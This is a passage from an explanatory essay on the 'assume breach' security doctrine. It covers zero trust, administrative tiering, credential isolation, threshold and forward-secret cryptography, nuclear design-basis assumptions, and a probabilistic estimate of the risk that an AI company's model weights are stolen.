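None of the American agencies forecasts in these documents that an intruder will obtain a particular protected asset. If the order's sentence about an inevitable breach is read as a forecast, so should the sentence before it, which states that zero trust "can ensure" containment. Neither the order nor NSA's advisory offers evidence for so strong a promise. Read this way, the two sentences predict that someone will get in and that the damage will stay limited, which gives little support to the claim that a particular asset will be stolen.

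Rose and colleagues are more careful. They write that no organisation can eliminate the risk, but that a well-built system "should prevent" a stolen account from reaching anything outside its normal work. The attacker could still reach whatever that work involves. In their example, an attacker with both the login and the office computer of someone in human resources "may still be able to access an employee database". They expect attackers to adapt by targeting accounts that already have the access they need. An intruder looking for payment records would target the finance staff, and one looking for a file of model weights would presumably target the few people whose job requires them to handle it.

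NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* also describes how the checks could fail. A zero-trust system has a central component that decides who may open what, and another that carries out the decisions. An attacker who controls the second could open resources that the rules would otherwise close. An attacker who can only read the rules could still learn which accounts are worth stealing. The document also says that zero trust "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally". By its own account, that holds only while attackers don't control these components and the rules are right.

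NSA works through two attacks besides the hijacked employee device. In one, an attacker tries to use a stolen password from a computer that the organisation doesn't recognise, and gets nothing. In the other, the attacker has hidden malicious code in a popular network product that the organisation has installed and keeps up to date, so the attacker starts inside equipment that a traditional network would trust completely. NSA expects the system to limit what the product can reach, and expects that its attempts to contact the attacker "would likely be blocked". All three cases are hypothetical, but they show that when NSA tells defenders to assume breach, it thinks they can still protect the data.

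The January 2025 order says that secure software development is "not sufficient" against "resourced and determined nation-state actors", the kind of attacker who matters most for a prized asset. The passage is about companies that sell software to the government, and the order goes on to ask for further measures to reduce the risk. The June order replaced the passage with a list of tasks.

OMB goes furthest in planning for a loss. Encrypting stored data protects it from someone who copies the disk, but not from an intruder who controls a program with permission to decrypt it. OMB therefore requires agencies that keep encrypted data in a commercial cloud to have a separate system record every attempt to decrypt it. The record has to be reliable "even if an application is compromised" and the adversary can read everything the application handles. The intruder has already reached the data in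 that case, so the record documents the theft without stopping it.

OMB's statement is still conditional, and OMB does not indicate how often it expects the condition to hold. How useful a record of an intrusion is depends on the asset. An agency that loses personnel files can use the record to find out whose files the intruder opened and warn those people. If a file's value depends on nobody else having a copy, its owner learns from the record only that the value is gone, unless an alarm sounds before most of the file has been copied out.

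## How does a system built for breach keep an intruder from the asset?

An intruder who controls an office computer can act as anyone who logs in to it. Whether the intruder can then reach the target asset depends on what those people's accounts can do and what defenses engineers have built. Engineers have several defenses, each designed to protect something even when the intruder already controls something else, such as a laptop, a password or a whole operating system. A defense fails when the intruder controls more than its designers assumed.

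### Attack graphs and administrative tiers

On a Windows network, an employee logs in once in the morning with a password or smartcard. Her computer then gets a ticket from the domain controller, keeps it in memory and presents it for her all day, so she can open shared files without logging in again. Anyone who takes over the computer can use the ticket too, even if she logged in with a smartcard. If she has administrative rights on other machines, the intruder can take those over, wait for more people to log in, and use their tickets in turn. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, call this an "identity snowball attack".

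An attack graph models a network more exactly than the picture that Jungles and colleagues later gave. Its points are computers, accounts and security groups (lists of accounts that share permissions), and an arrow runs from X to Y if whoever controls X can control Y. A computer points to every account logged in to it, and an account points to the groups it belongs to. Accounts and groups point to the machines they administer. The intruder can reach anything on a path of arrows that starts at the foothold.

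Suppose an intruder tricks an accountant into opening a malicious file. The chain to the domain controller might run like this:

| The intruder controls | Why that leads further | Can the defender remove the link? |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's PC | A server administrator logged in to it last week to fix a fault, and her login is still in memory | Yes: bar server administrators from logging in to workstations |
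| The server administrator's account | It has full rights over a file server | Hardly: running that server is her job |
| The file server | A domain administrator logged in to it to install an update | Yes: bar domain administrators from logging in to ordinary servers |
| The domain administrator's account | It has full rights over the domain controller | No: the account exists for this purpose |

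Logins are the links that a defender can remove. Jungles and colleagues built their tier model on this. Tier 0 contains everything that controls the domain controllers, tier 1 the servers and tier 2 the workstations. An account that controls a higher tier may not log in to a machine in a lower one, because that could leave its credentials there. Someone who looks after both servers and laptops gets two accounts with different passwords. Administrators don't read email or browse the web on the computers they use for administrative work.

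CISA's red team gained access to both a workstation and a server at the infrastructure operator through one successful email to an employee with administrative rights. The rules would probably have prevented this, because with separate accounts the email would have given the team access only to the workstation. But the team had three months and might have found another way.

Dunagan and colleagues calculated how much such changes can achieve, using eight and a half days of records from March 2007. The records covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts at one large, unnamed organisation. They picked 1,000 machines at random and worked out how far an intruder could get from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. Even if every ticket vanished immediately after login, an intruder starting from a typical machine could reach over 700 machines within a day.

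Their program then proposed changes in ten rounds. The researchers accepted 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals, using guidelines meant to exclude any change that would stop people doing their jobs. Most of the accepted changes did one of these:

- withdrew administrative rights from groups that had thousands of members;
- rewrote automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account;
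- kept powerful accounts from logging in to ordinary machines.

After the ten rounds, only 41 machines in a fresh sample of 1,000 could still lead to more than 1,000 others. Simpler rules of thumb did much worse. Stripping rights from the riskiest groups left 503 such machines, limiting the riskiest accounts to one computer each left 776, and doing both left 240. These rules treat each account or group separately, but the danger comes from the connections between them.

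These figures come from a calculation that nobody tested by attacking the network. Dunagan and colleagues also counted the starting points from which an intruder could take over a large part of the network, which is a little different from measuring the safety of one asset, because an intruder who wants one file needs only one path to it. An intruder with footholds on 17 randomly chosen machines would still have about an even chance that at least one was among the remaining 4.1%. The researchers doubted that anyone could reduce that share to zero, because important administrators have to log in somewhere.

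Tiers have two further weaknesses. The first is that more people have tier 0 control than it appears. Jungles and colleagues point out that if a domain controller runs as a virtual machine, anyone who administers the physical host or runs management software installed on it is in effect a domain administrator. The second is that tiers protect control over machines, but many valuable files are open to people who administer none. The same paper lists researchers and administrative assistants among the accounts that attackers may target, and both would normally work in tier 2.

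The advice is still current. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, covers 17 techniques the agencies have seen attackers use against Active Directory, the Windows system for managing accounts and permissions. SecurityWeek reports that the agencies put securing privileged access first and suggest a tiered model for this.

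### Zero-trust checks and segmentation

Tiers govern administrators. Zero trust applies a similar suspicion to every request for access, using two components that Rose and colleagues call the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. A request passes through them as follows:

1. An employee's laptop asks for a resource, such as a database.
2. The enforcement point, a gateway in front of the database, holds the request and refers it to the decision point.
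3. The decision point compares the request with the organisation's policy. It considers who is asking and how sure it is of that, whether the device is known and up to date, and whether the time, place and pattern of use are normal.
4. The enforcement point opens a connection to that one database, or refuses.
5. The system logs the decision, and may repeat the check while the connection stays open.

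The design assumes that an intruder may control the network and individual accounts and devices. It protects everything that policy does not allow the intruder's account to open from the intruder's device.

The placement of an enforcement point determines how much an intruder can reach after passing it. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind one to an airport boarding area, where everyone is trusted after a single security check. They call such an area an "implicit trust zone" and want it to be as small as possible, because a checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it. An intruder who gets past a gateway protecting forty databases can reach all forty, but if each database has its own gateway, the intruder has to pass a new check for each one.

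As the human resources example showed, the checks don't stop an intruder who has taken over the right person's account and laptop. Anyone who can edit the access rules can grant access to anything, so Rose and colleagues want the system to log every rule change for auditing. Software agents that help run the network are another weak point. An agent may need only a simple digital key where a human administrator would need multifactor authentication, and an intruder could steal that key or trick the agent into granting access.

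Segmentation divides a network into zones and lets only specified connections cross between them. To protect the other zones, engineers accept that they may lose every machine in one. According to Jungles and colleagues, segmentation also makes an intruder using stolen logins easier to detect. The NSA recommends both large zones and very small ones, down to individual systems.

A zone's isolation depends on which connections it permits. If an administrative password works on both sides of a boundary that lets administrators through, an intruder with the password can cross too. Systems for backup, software updates and device management are especially hard to isolate because they need access to nearly every zone. CISA's red team used one such system to take over workstations across the operator's network.

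At the extreme, an organisation can cut a resource off from the network and let people use it only from a terminal connected directly to it. Rose and colleagues call this "disproportionately restrictive in the majority of cases", because people would struggle to get their work done. That is surely right for a payroll system, but it is less obvious for a single asset that few people need and that the organisation could never replace.

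### Keeping secrets from a compromised computer

An intruder who finds a signing key in an ordinary file can copy it and use it from anywhere, for years. Engineers can prevent this by generating the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that has no command for releasing it. A server sends the module a message, and the module returns a signature. Smartcards and the security chips in laptops work much the same way.

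This design protects the key even if an intruder controls the whole server, including its operating system. The intruder can still use the key, by sending the module their own messages and getting valid signatures back. Jungles and colleagues give the same warning about smartcards: entering the PIN or connecting the device gives that computer its permissions, even if only temporarily. Once defenders remove the intruder, the intruder can't sign anything new. The owner still has to find and revoke whatever the intruder already signed, which is much easier if the module kept a log.

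The method suits keys because, unlike most files, a key can be used without leaving the module. Even if the key that encrypts a document never leaves the module, the readable text appears in the computer's memory whenever an authorised program opens the document, and an intruder with access to that memory can copy the text.

Microsoft applied the same idea to the logins that make identity snowball attacks possible. Windows used to keep them in the memory of an ordinary system process, where attackers read them with a tool called Mimikatz. SpecterOps' *Catching Credential Guard Off Guard* (2025) describes Credential Guard, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 10 in 2015 to stop this. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that starts beneath Windows, runs a second, much smaller system in memory that Windows cannot read. An isolated process in that system protects the logins. Windows holds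 only encrypted copies, and when it needs to prove a user's identity to another machine, the isolated process produces the proof.

Credential Guard thus protects password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords that Windows accepts in place of the originals) and the tickets that employees receive when they log in, even if an intruder controls the entire Windows operating system. Microsoft says the feature does not protect against keystroke-recording software, someone with physical access, or theft of the account database on a domain controller. It also does not stop malware on the PC from using the employee's privileges while she is logged in, so Microsoft recommends dedicated PCs for people with access to high-value assets.

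An intruder can also attack Credential Guard directly. Windows has turned it on by default since Windows 11 version 22H2, but a privileged user can turn it off, according to CISA's *Enable Credential Guard (CM0088)* (2025). Doing so doesn't reveal the secrets already stored, but it exposes the password hashes from later logins. CISA recommends a setting that locks the feature on so that nobody can disable it remotely. Ten years of isolation had made credential theft harder, but in October 2025 SpecterOps reported new ways to extract credentials from fully patched Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 systems with modern protections turned on.

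### A second approver, detection and eviction

Some systems refuse to carry out a sensitive action, such as exporting a whole database, until a second authorised person approves it. This safeguard is designed to work even if one person is fully compromised, whether an intruder has taken over their account or they have turned against their employer.

If an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of controlling each approver, the chance of controlling both is one in a hundred only if the two chances are independent, and they rarely are. If both approvers work on computers managed by the same domain controller, an intruder who controls it can act as both of them, and the chance returns to something near one in ten. The approval system also has an administrator, who may be able to change its rules. The protection covers only actions that go through the system, so a person who can read the database server's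 disk directly does not need approval. An approver who receives thirty requests a day may also stop reading them.

Detection starts from a worse position, in which the intruder is already using a valid login. Jungles and colleagues advise defenders to look for the use of stolen logins more than for the theft, because the evidence of the theft is on a computer the intruder controls. Using a login leaves traces elsewhere, for example when an account logs in from an unfamiliar machine or while its owner is on holiday. Misuse is easiest to spot on a network with strict rules about who logs in where. If domain administrators never log in to workstations, a single attempt to do so is worth investigating, whereas on a looser network it would look routine.

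An intruder who does only what the account's owner normally does may not set off any of these alarms. If the calculation from the 2007 records is roughly right, defenders on a network like that one would also have to notice an intruder within hours to keep them off hundreds of machines.

Once defenders notice an intruder, they still need to get them out. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* distinguishes "eradication", the removal of malicious software and back doors, from "eviction", a coordinated effort to remove the intruder and prevent them from returning or retaliating. The difference matters because an intruder who notices the response may secure their access or come back later. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA, quoted by MeriTalk, said that organisations have struggled over the years to identify the right steps and "the correct sequencing of actions".

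CISA released a free tool to help with this in July 2025 (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). Defenders enter the attacker's methods by their numbers in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and receive a list of countermeasures, such as enabling Credential Guard, from a database of more than 100. CISA warns that the database may not be current, and a list can only address the methods that defenders have noticed. Eviction also can't protect data that the intruder has already copied.

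### How cryptographers define it

Cryptographers apply this way of thinking most precisely. They define which secrets the attacker gets, then prove what the attacker still can't do.

Suppose an eavesdropper records a year of encrypted conversations between Alice and Bob, then steals Alice's long-term private key. If Alice and Bob protected the key to each conversation with that long-term key, the eavesdropper can now read all of them. A protocol with forward secrecy prevents this, so the stolen key doesn't let the eavesdropper read any of the recorded conversations.

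Forward secrecy usually comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a number g and a system of arithmetic in which raising g to a power is easy but recovering the power from the result is believed to be infeasible. For each conversation, Alice picks a random number a and sends gᵃ, and Bob picks a random number b and sends gᵇ. Each can then compute gᵃᵇ, from which they derive the conversation's key. They use their long-term keys only to sign these messages, so that each knows who the other is. Afterwards they delete a, b and the conversation's key. A thief who recorded the conversation and later steals a signing key has gᵃ and gᵇ, but the signing key doesn't help compute gᵃᵇ.

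Forward secrecy is formally defined by a game. An attacker controls the network and may obtain the long-term keys once a conversation has ended. A referee then tosses a coin and gives the attacker either that conversation's real key or a random string. The protocol has forward secrecy if no attacker with feasible computing time can tell which it was with a probability noticeably better than one half. The proof shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

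The game's only restriction is that the attacker may not learn a or b, because either one is enough to compute the key. Real systems often fail to protect these values. For example, some software keeps a for hours and reuses it. A phone may also store the decrypted messages, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the underlying problem. Forward secrecy doesn't protect later conversations either, since a thief with Alice's long-term key can impersonate her.

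Post-compromise security concerns those later conversations. Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cas Cremers and Luke Garratt gave it its first formal definitions in 2016. It sounds impossible at first, because an attacker who has copied everything on Alice's phone knows everything that the phone knows. The way out is for the phone to choose a new random number after the attacker has gone. In the messaging app Signal, the two phones regularly exchange fresh Diffie–Hellman values as the conversation goes back and forth, and they compute:

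new key = H(old key, fresh shared value)

Here H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The attacker has the old key but doesn't know the fresh value, so they can't feasibly compute the new key.

The guarantee holds only if, after the theft, Alice and Bob complete at least one exchange in which the attacker does not interfere. An attacker who is quick enough can use the stolen secrets to send their own value in Alice's name and stay in the middle of the conversation. An attacker whose malware is still on the phone can read each new random number as the phone creates it, so post-compromise security starts to work only after the attacker has been evicted. The 2016 definitions also cover a milder case that matches the hardware module, in which the attacker could use Alice's long-term key for a while but never copied it.

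Threshold schemes protect a secret by dividing it into shares among n holders. Any t of them can recover it together, but an attacker with fewer than t shares learns nothing about it. With t = 2 and n = 3, for example, any two of the three holders can recover the secret, and an attacker who steals one share learns nothing. Adi Shamir published the best-known scheme in 1979.

Let the secret be 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 4, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. The three holders receive these shares:

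- holder 1 gets f(1) = 11, which is 0 modulo 11;
- holder 2 gets f(2) = 15, which is 4;
- holder 3 gets f(3) = 19, which is 8.

Two points determine a line. Holders 1 and 3 find the slope, (8 − 0) ÷ (3 − 1) = 4, and subtract it from the value at x = 1 to get the value at x = 0. The result is 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

Now suppose that an intruder takes over holder 2's computer and learns that f(2) = 4. If the secret were 0, a slope of 2 would produce this share. If it were 5, a slope of 5 would. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the intruder is no better off than before. For larger t, the scheme replaces the line with a curve, a polynomial of degree t − 1. The general statement is that for every possible secret s and any t − 1 shares,

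Pr(secret = s | those shares) = Pr(secret = s).

Unlike forward secrecy, this holds however much computing power the intruder has.

One more share removes the protection completely, because an intruder who has shares 1 and 3 can do the same sum as their owners. The number t therefore means little if the holders have a weakness in common. If one person administers all three servers, an intruder who steals that person's account can get all three shares.

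A patient intruder might also collect shares one at a time over several years. To prevent this, the holders can refresh their shares by jointly generating a random line that passes through zero, say 3x, and adding its values to their shares, which become 3, 10 and 6. The secret is still 7, but an intruder who has holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would calculate 1. As long as the holders delete their old shares, the intruder must steal two shares between one refresh and the next.

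If the holders send their shares to one computer when somebody needs the secret, that computer briefly holds all of it, and an intruder there has no need to steal any shares. Cryptographers can avoid this for signing keys by having each holder use a share to compute part of a signature. Any t of these parts combine into a complete signature without the key ever existing in one place. A file that a program has to read in full is harder to protect this way, because the shares ordinarily have to be combined in some machine's memory before the program can use the file.

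## Does a design assumption say how likely the event is?

Engineers design every defence against an intruder by first assuming some loss, such as a hijacked account or a server the attacker controls. This is called a design assumption. Engineers make it so that the system will survive the loss, however likely it is. Cryptographers and nuclear engineers used design assumptions long before Microsoft wrote "assume breach", and some of them explained what they meant.

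### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six rules for a good military cipher. The best known is the second, which Knowino's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates as saying that a cipher's method must not need to be secret, and its falling into the enemy's hands "should not cause problems". In the modern form given in Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. A key is the secret setting, such as a string of random digits, that the sender and receiver share.

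Suppose designers rely on the enemy not knowing how a cipher machine works, and the enemy captures one. Every message sent on that type of machine may become readable, and the army has to replace all the machines. If designers assume that the enemy knows how the machine works, and the enemy never finds out, the designers have wasted some effort on stronger keys. They can see that the first mistake is much worse without estimating how often enemies capture machines.

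Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the assumption into mathematical form in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a set of possible transformations of a message, one for each key. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the whole set and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. He also assumes that the enemy can intercept and record whatever the sender transmits, and in one part of the paper he gives the enemy unlimited time.

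Shannon then shows that the outcome depends on the cipher. In simple substitution, the sender replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such alphabets, yet he calculates that about 30 letters of intercepted English are usually enough to leave only one plausible solution. He also proves that "perfect secrecy" is possible, meaning that an enemy who intercepts a message learns nothing about its contents. This requires as many possible keys as there are possible messages. The enemy knows the system in both cases but can read the message only in the first, so the assumption can't be a prediction that the enemy will read the message.

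Shannon expected readers to object that codebreakers often don't know which system they face. He had two answers:

- The assumption demands less than it seems to. If the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher the sender used, Shannon counts the choice of type as part of the key, so his model already covers the enemy's ignorance.
- The assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

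Shannon's second answer contains both a design assumption and a forecast. "Pessimistic and hence safe" is a reason to adopt the assumption even if the enemy will probably never learn the system. "In the long run realistic" is a prediction that the enemy will. Shannon makes no such prediction about the key, which he assumes is sent by a route the enemy can't intercept, such as a messenger. His mathematics is about what an enemy who knows the system can do without the key.

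### Accidents that nobody expects

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires companies to design reactors for a list of accidents. Its glossary defines a "design-basis accident" as "a postulated accident" that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. A 2023 draft revision of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, the guide its staff use to review licence applications, sorts events by how often the agency expects them to happen.

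| Category | How often NRC expects it | Example | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | One or more times in the plant's life | Loss of power from the grid | Keep the metal casing around the fuel intact |
| Postulated accident | Not in the plant's life | Complete rupture of the largest cooling pipe | Limit damage to the fuel and keep the core coolable |
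| Beyond-design-basis event | So rarely that the original designers did not fully consider it | Station blackout, the loss of both outside and on-site power | Cope, though staff use realistic figures instead of deliberately pessimistic ones |

Engineers design for events in both of the first two categories. They will probably see the grid fail and will probably never see the largest pipe rupture, so designing for an event doesn't show which of the two categories it belongs to.

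A reactor's emergency cooling system must be able to replace the water lost if the largest pipe in the main cooling circuit breaks completely and suddenly. But NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) says this break is "widely recognized as an extremely unlikely event". Such breaks are too rare for operating records to show how often they happen, so NRC staff asked a panel of twelve experts to estimate the frequency of breaks of different sizes.

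NRC's *White Paper on Continued Applicability of NUREG-1903* describes how the staff used the results to define a smaller break as an alternative, starting from the size they expected about once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. Over 60 years, a reactor has about a 0.06% chance of such a break. The complete rupture of the largest pipe should be rarer still. These figures are rough, because the panel's estimates varied a great deal and the result depends on how the staff combined them. Even so, engineers design for a rupture that they consider very unlikely.

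They assume the rupture because of the damage it could cause. NRC staff write that an event's risk depends on both its frequency and the severity of its consequences, and they want about the same low level of risk from each event on the list. A rare event can therefore belong on the list if it could leave a reactor core without water.

The plant must also survive the accident with some of its safety equipment broken. The binding rules, which CustomsMobile reprints as *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, call this designing against a "single failure", meaning an occurrence that leaves a component unable to do its safety job. Several failures with one cause count as one. Engineers check the system with one active component broken, such as a pump, and all the passive ones working, then with one passive component broken, such as a pipe, and all the active ones working. An NRC advisory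 committee explained in 2005 that the purpose is to make safety systems highly reliable by having spare equipment.

If these assumptions were forecasts, they would contradict one another. A plant must have electricity from the grid and from its own supply, and the rules require each to be sufficient "assuming the other system is not functioning". An engineer who follows the rules first assumes that the grid is down and the plant's own supply works, then assumes the opposite. A security engineer who requires two people to approve a database export reasons the same way, supposing that an intruder controls only the first approver, then only the second.

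In a paper about a different kind of accident, NRC staff wrote that the pipe-break rule "takes no account of the probabilities" of a break, a power loss or a single failure. They said one advantage of such a rule is that it is easy to understand and enforce.

Likelihood still matters in deciding what goes on the list. *Beyond design-basis accidents*, an archived entry from the agency's glossary, covers accidents that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they seemed too unlikely. The binding rules also let designers ignore some mechanical effects of a pipe rupture, such as the broken pipe whipping about, if analyses approved by the commission show that the rupture is extremely improbable. *Doubled-ended breaks in reactor primary piping* found the chance of a complete rupture extremely low at Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants, and recommended that the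 agency consider dropping the event itself from the design basis for the main cooling loops of Westinghouse plants.

A design assumption gives some information about probability, because somebody thought the event likely enough to prepare for, but that may not be very likely. Suppose a precaution against a $500 million loss costs $1 million a year. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. An engineer who recommends it must think the yearly chance of the loss is at least that high, but could still think the loss will probably never happen. The larger the loss, the smaller the probability that justifies preparing for it. A company that thinks its model weights are extremely valuable has good reason to assume a breach even if it considers theft improbable.

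### From "assume breach" to stolen weights

Someone who concludes from the doctrine that an attacker will steal a company's model weights is probably reasoning roughly like this:

1. Security engineers assume that attackers are inside their organisations' networks.
2. Therefore, attackers do get inside organisations' networks.
3. Therefore, an attacker will get inside the network of the company that holds these weights.
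4. An attacker inside that network will reach the weights and copy them out.
5. Therefore, an attacker will steal these weights.

In line 1, "assume" means "act as if", but line 2 follows only if it means "believe". By the same reasoning, we could conclude that reactors' largest cooling pipes do rupture because nuclear engineers assume they have. The premise is true and the conclusion is false for nearly every reactor, so the form of the argument is invalid.

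The second line may still be true. Officials have said that breaches are inevitable, and attackers have broken into many organisations. These would be equally good reasons to believe it if no engineer had ever adopted the doctrine.

**From "some organisation" (2) to "this one" (3).** Suppose 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a break-in this year. At least one break-in is almost certain, since the chance that all of them escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Yet any particular company has a 99% chance of avoiding one. So a statement like "companies get hacked" can be true because of what happens to a few companies.

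For a leading AI company, this step is probably not a serious weakness as far as entry is concerned. The company has many employees and something that governments and criminals want, so its chance of a break-in is presumably well above average. The difficulty is that "an attacker will get in" can come true in ways that have nothing to do with the weights:

- One of Bejtlich's opportunistic attackers might encrypt the payroll files, demand a ransom and never look for a model.
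- An intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer is further from the weights than one who takes over the computer of a researcher who works with them.
- "Sooner or later" has no deadline. Weights are worth most while few other organisations have a comparable model, and an intruder who arrives after that period gets something less valuable.

The fifth line requires an attacker who wants the weights to get into a useful part of the network while the weights still matter. The evidence for the second line covers any attacker, anywhere in the organisation, at any time.

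Line 4 goes from a foothold to the asset, and none of the earlier lines supports that step. In the reactor version, this would be the claim that the core will melt once the pipe has ruptured. Engineers assume the rupture so that they can design the reactor to keep the core from melting, and the NRC requires them to show that the core would stay coolable.

The agency's rule for expected events is an even closer parallel. An anticipated occurrence, such as the loss of grid power, must not turn into an accident unless something else fails independently. Applied to a network, the rule would require that a stolen laptop not lead to the loss of the weights by itself. A company where any researcher's laptop can download the weights would break this rule, and the fourth line is close to true there. The line is much more doubtful at a company where the laptop is only the first of several things an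 intruder must control. Both companies could sincerely say that they assume breach, just as Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system applies to both weak and strong ciphers.

Unlike a burst pipe, however, an intruder looks for weaknesses. The fourth line should therefore get a higher probability than its reactor version, though an intruder's persistence doesn't make success certain.

### Putting numbers on the three stages

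The chance that a company loses an asset in a given year is a product of three probabilities:

P(asset lost) = P(entry) × P(reaches asset | entry) × P(gets it out | reaches asset)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that an intruder reaches the asset, given that they have got in. The formula is exact if an intruder must get in before reaching the asset and must reach it before taking it. An employee who tries to steal the asset can count as an intruder who has already got in.

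An engineer who assumes breach sets the chance of a breach to 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder then has a 0.3 chance of reaching the weights and, after reaching them, a 0.2 chance of getting them out. The chance of theft is 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%. If both later chances are 0.9 instead, it is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%. Two engineers who both assume breach could hold these two views without disagreeing about the doctrine.

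The table shows what happens if entry is less than certain.

| Chance of reaching the asset, and of getting it out | Entry certain | Entry 90% likely | Entry 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 6% | 5.4% | 3% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 81% | 73% | 41% |

Lowering the chance of entry from 100% to 50% halves the risk, while changing the chances of the two later steps changes it by a factor of more than 13. Debates about whether breaches are inevitable are therefore mostly about the chance of entry, which matters least here. Someone who assumes entry is certain would need to put the chances of both later steps at about 97.5% to be 95% confident that an attacker will get the weights this year.

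Defences need not be excellent to keep an intruder's chance of success to about 0.3. Suppose an intruder has to get past four obstacles to reach the asset, and each stops only one intruder in four. If the obstacles fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. A capable attacker, however, may be able to make them fail together.

### Reasons to hear a forecast in it

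A design assumption can also be a forecast. Shannon thought his was realistic in the long run, and the NRC fully expects the anticipated occurrences on its list to happen. "Assume breach" is usually both an assumption and a forecast when it refers to attackers getting in. Many of the people who say it have investigated intrusions that the public never hears about, so their belief that attackers will get in is itself evidence.

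For a large, well-known company over several years, nearly all of this seems true. It doesn't change the estimates above, which already treat entry as certain.

An advocate of the forecast could go on to argue that the doctrine's popularity is evidence about the later stages too. A belief or practice is evidence for a claim only so far as people would be less likely to hold it if the claim were false. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company's defences are hopeless, with an 81% risk of theft, and an 80% chance that they are decent, with a 6% risk. Suppose also that engineers would say "we assume breach" at 95% of hopeless companies and 85% of decent ones. Hearing them say it should raise the observer's 20% to about 22%:

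(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.85) ≈ 0.22

Hearing an AI company's engineers say "assume breach" should change an observer's estimate of the risk of weight theft only slightly, because they would say it whether the risk was high or low. Learning that the company's own red team had taken the weights in four out of five exercises would change the estimate much more.

**Capable attackers and correlated stages.** Multiplying 0.3 by 0.2 can badly understate the danger if both figures describe the average intruder. Suppose that one intruder in five is highly capable and gets past each stage nine times out of ten. The other four reach the asset 15% of the time, and would get it out 2.5% of the time if they were put in front of it. The averages across all intruders are still 0.3 and 0.2, so multiplying them gives 6%. The true figure is:

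(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.15 × 0.025) = 0.165

That is 16.5%, nearly three times as high. Most of the intruders who reach the asset are the capable ones, and they rarely fail at the last stage. The formula is still correct, because its third factor is the chance that an intruder who has reached the asset succeeds at the last stage. That chance is 0.55 in this example, so 0.2 was the wrong number to use.

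Reactor engineers face a similar problem. The introduction to the NRC's design criteria lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that still need work. In a reactor, such failures might come from a design flaw that several pumps share. An attacker looks for shared weaknesses on purpose. The single-failure definition helps find them. If two approvers depend on the same domain controller, losing both through that controller counts as one failure, so an engineer using the definition would reject the design.

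If the company knows that a skilled foreign intelligence service wants its weights, the average intruder is irrelevant, and the risk in the example is 81%. But that figure depends on the assumption that such an attacker succeeds nine times out of ten at each stage. Evidence for that has to come from real intrusions and tests of the company's defences.

A 6% annual risk of theft adds up. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%, and it passes 50% in the twelfth year. The same calculation applies to five companies that each run an independent 6% risk in a single year. Somebody who cares whether a hostile state gets any frontier model should worry about the 27%, even if each company thinks itself fairly safe.

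Independence may be the wrong assumption here as well, and this time it can overstate the risk. Suppose the 6% is the chance that the defences have a hole this attacker can find, and that the attacker would find any such hole in the first year. A first year without a theft would then mean there is no such hole, so the risk over five years is still 6%. A real company's five-year risk probably lies between 6% and 27%, as long as the defences and the attacker's skill stay about the same.

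The yearly odds rarely stay the same. If the defenders halve the risk each year, from 6% to 3% to 1.5%, the total never reaches 12%, however many years the attacker keeps trying. If the attacker improves faster than the defenders, the total can climb well past 27%. "Sooner or later" fairly describes a risk that stays at 6% a year indefinitely, but a company that assumes breach has committed itself to trying to lower the yearly risk.

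## When intruders got in, did they get what they came for?

How often intruders get from a foothold to the target asset is a factual question that calculations with invented numbers can't answer. Since 2011, governments and companies have given fairly detailed accounts of several intrusions by capable attackers. Some of these attackers took nearly everything they seemed to want, while others got much less.

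### Intruders who got it

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese state began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. It opened the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558*. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns.

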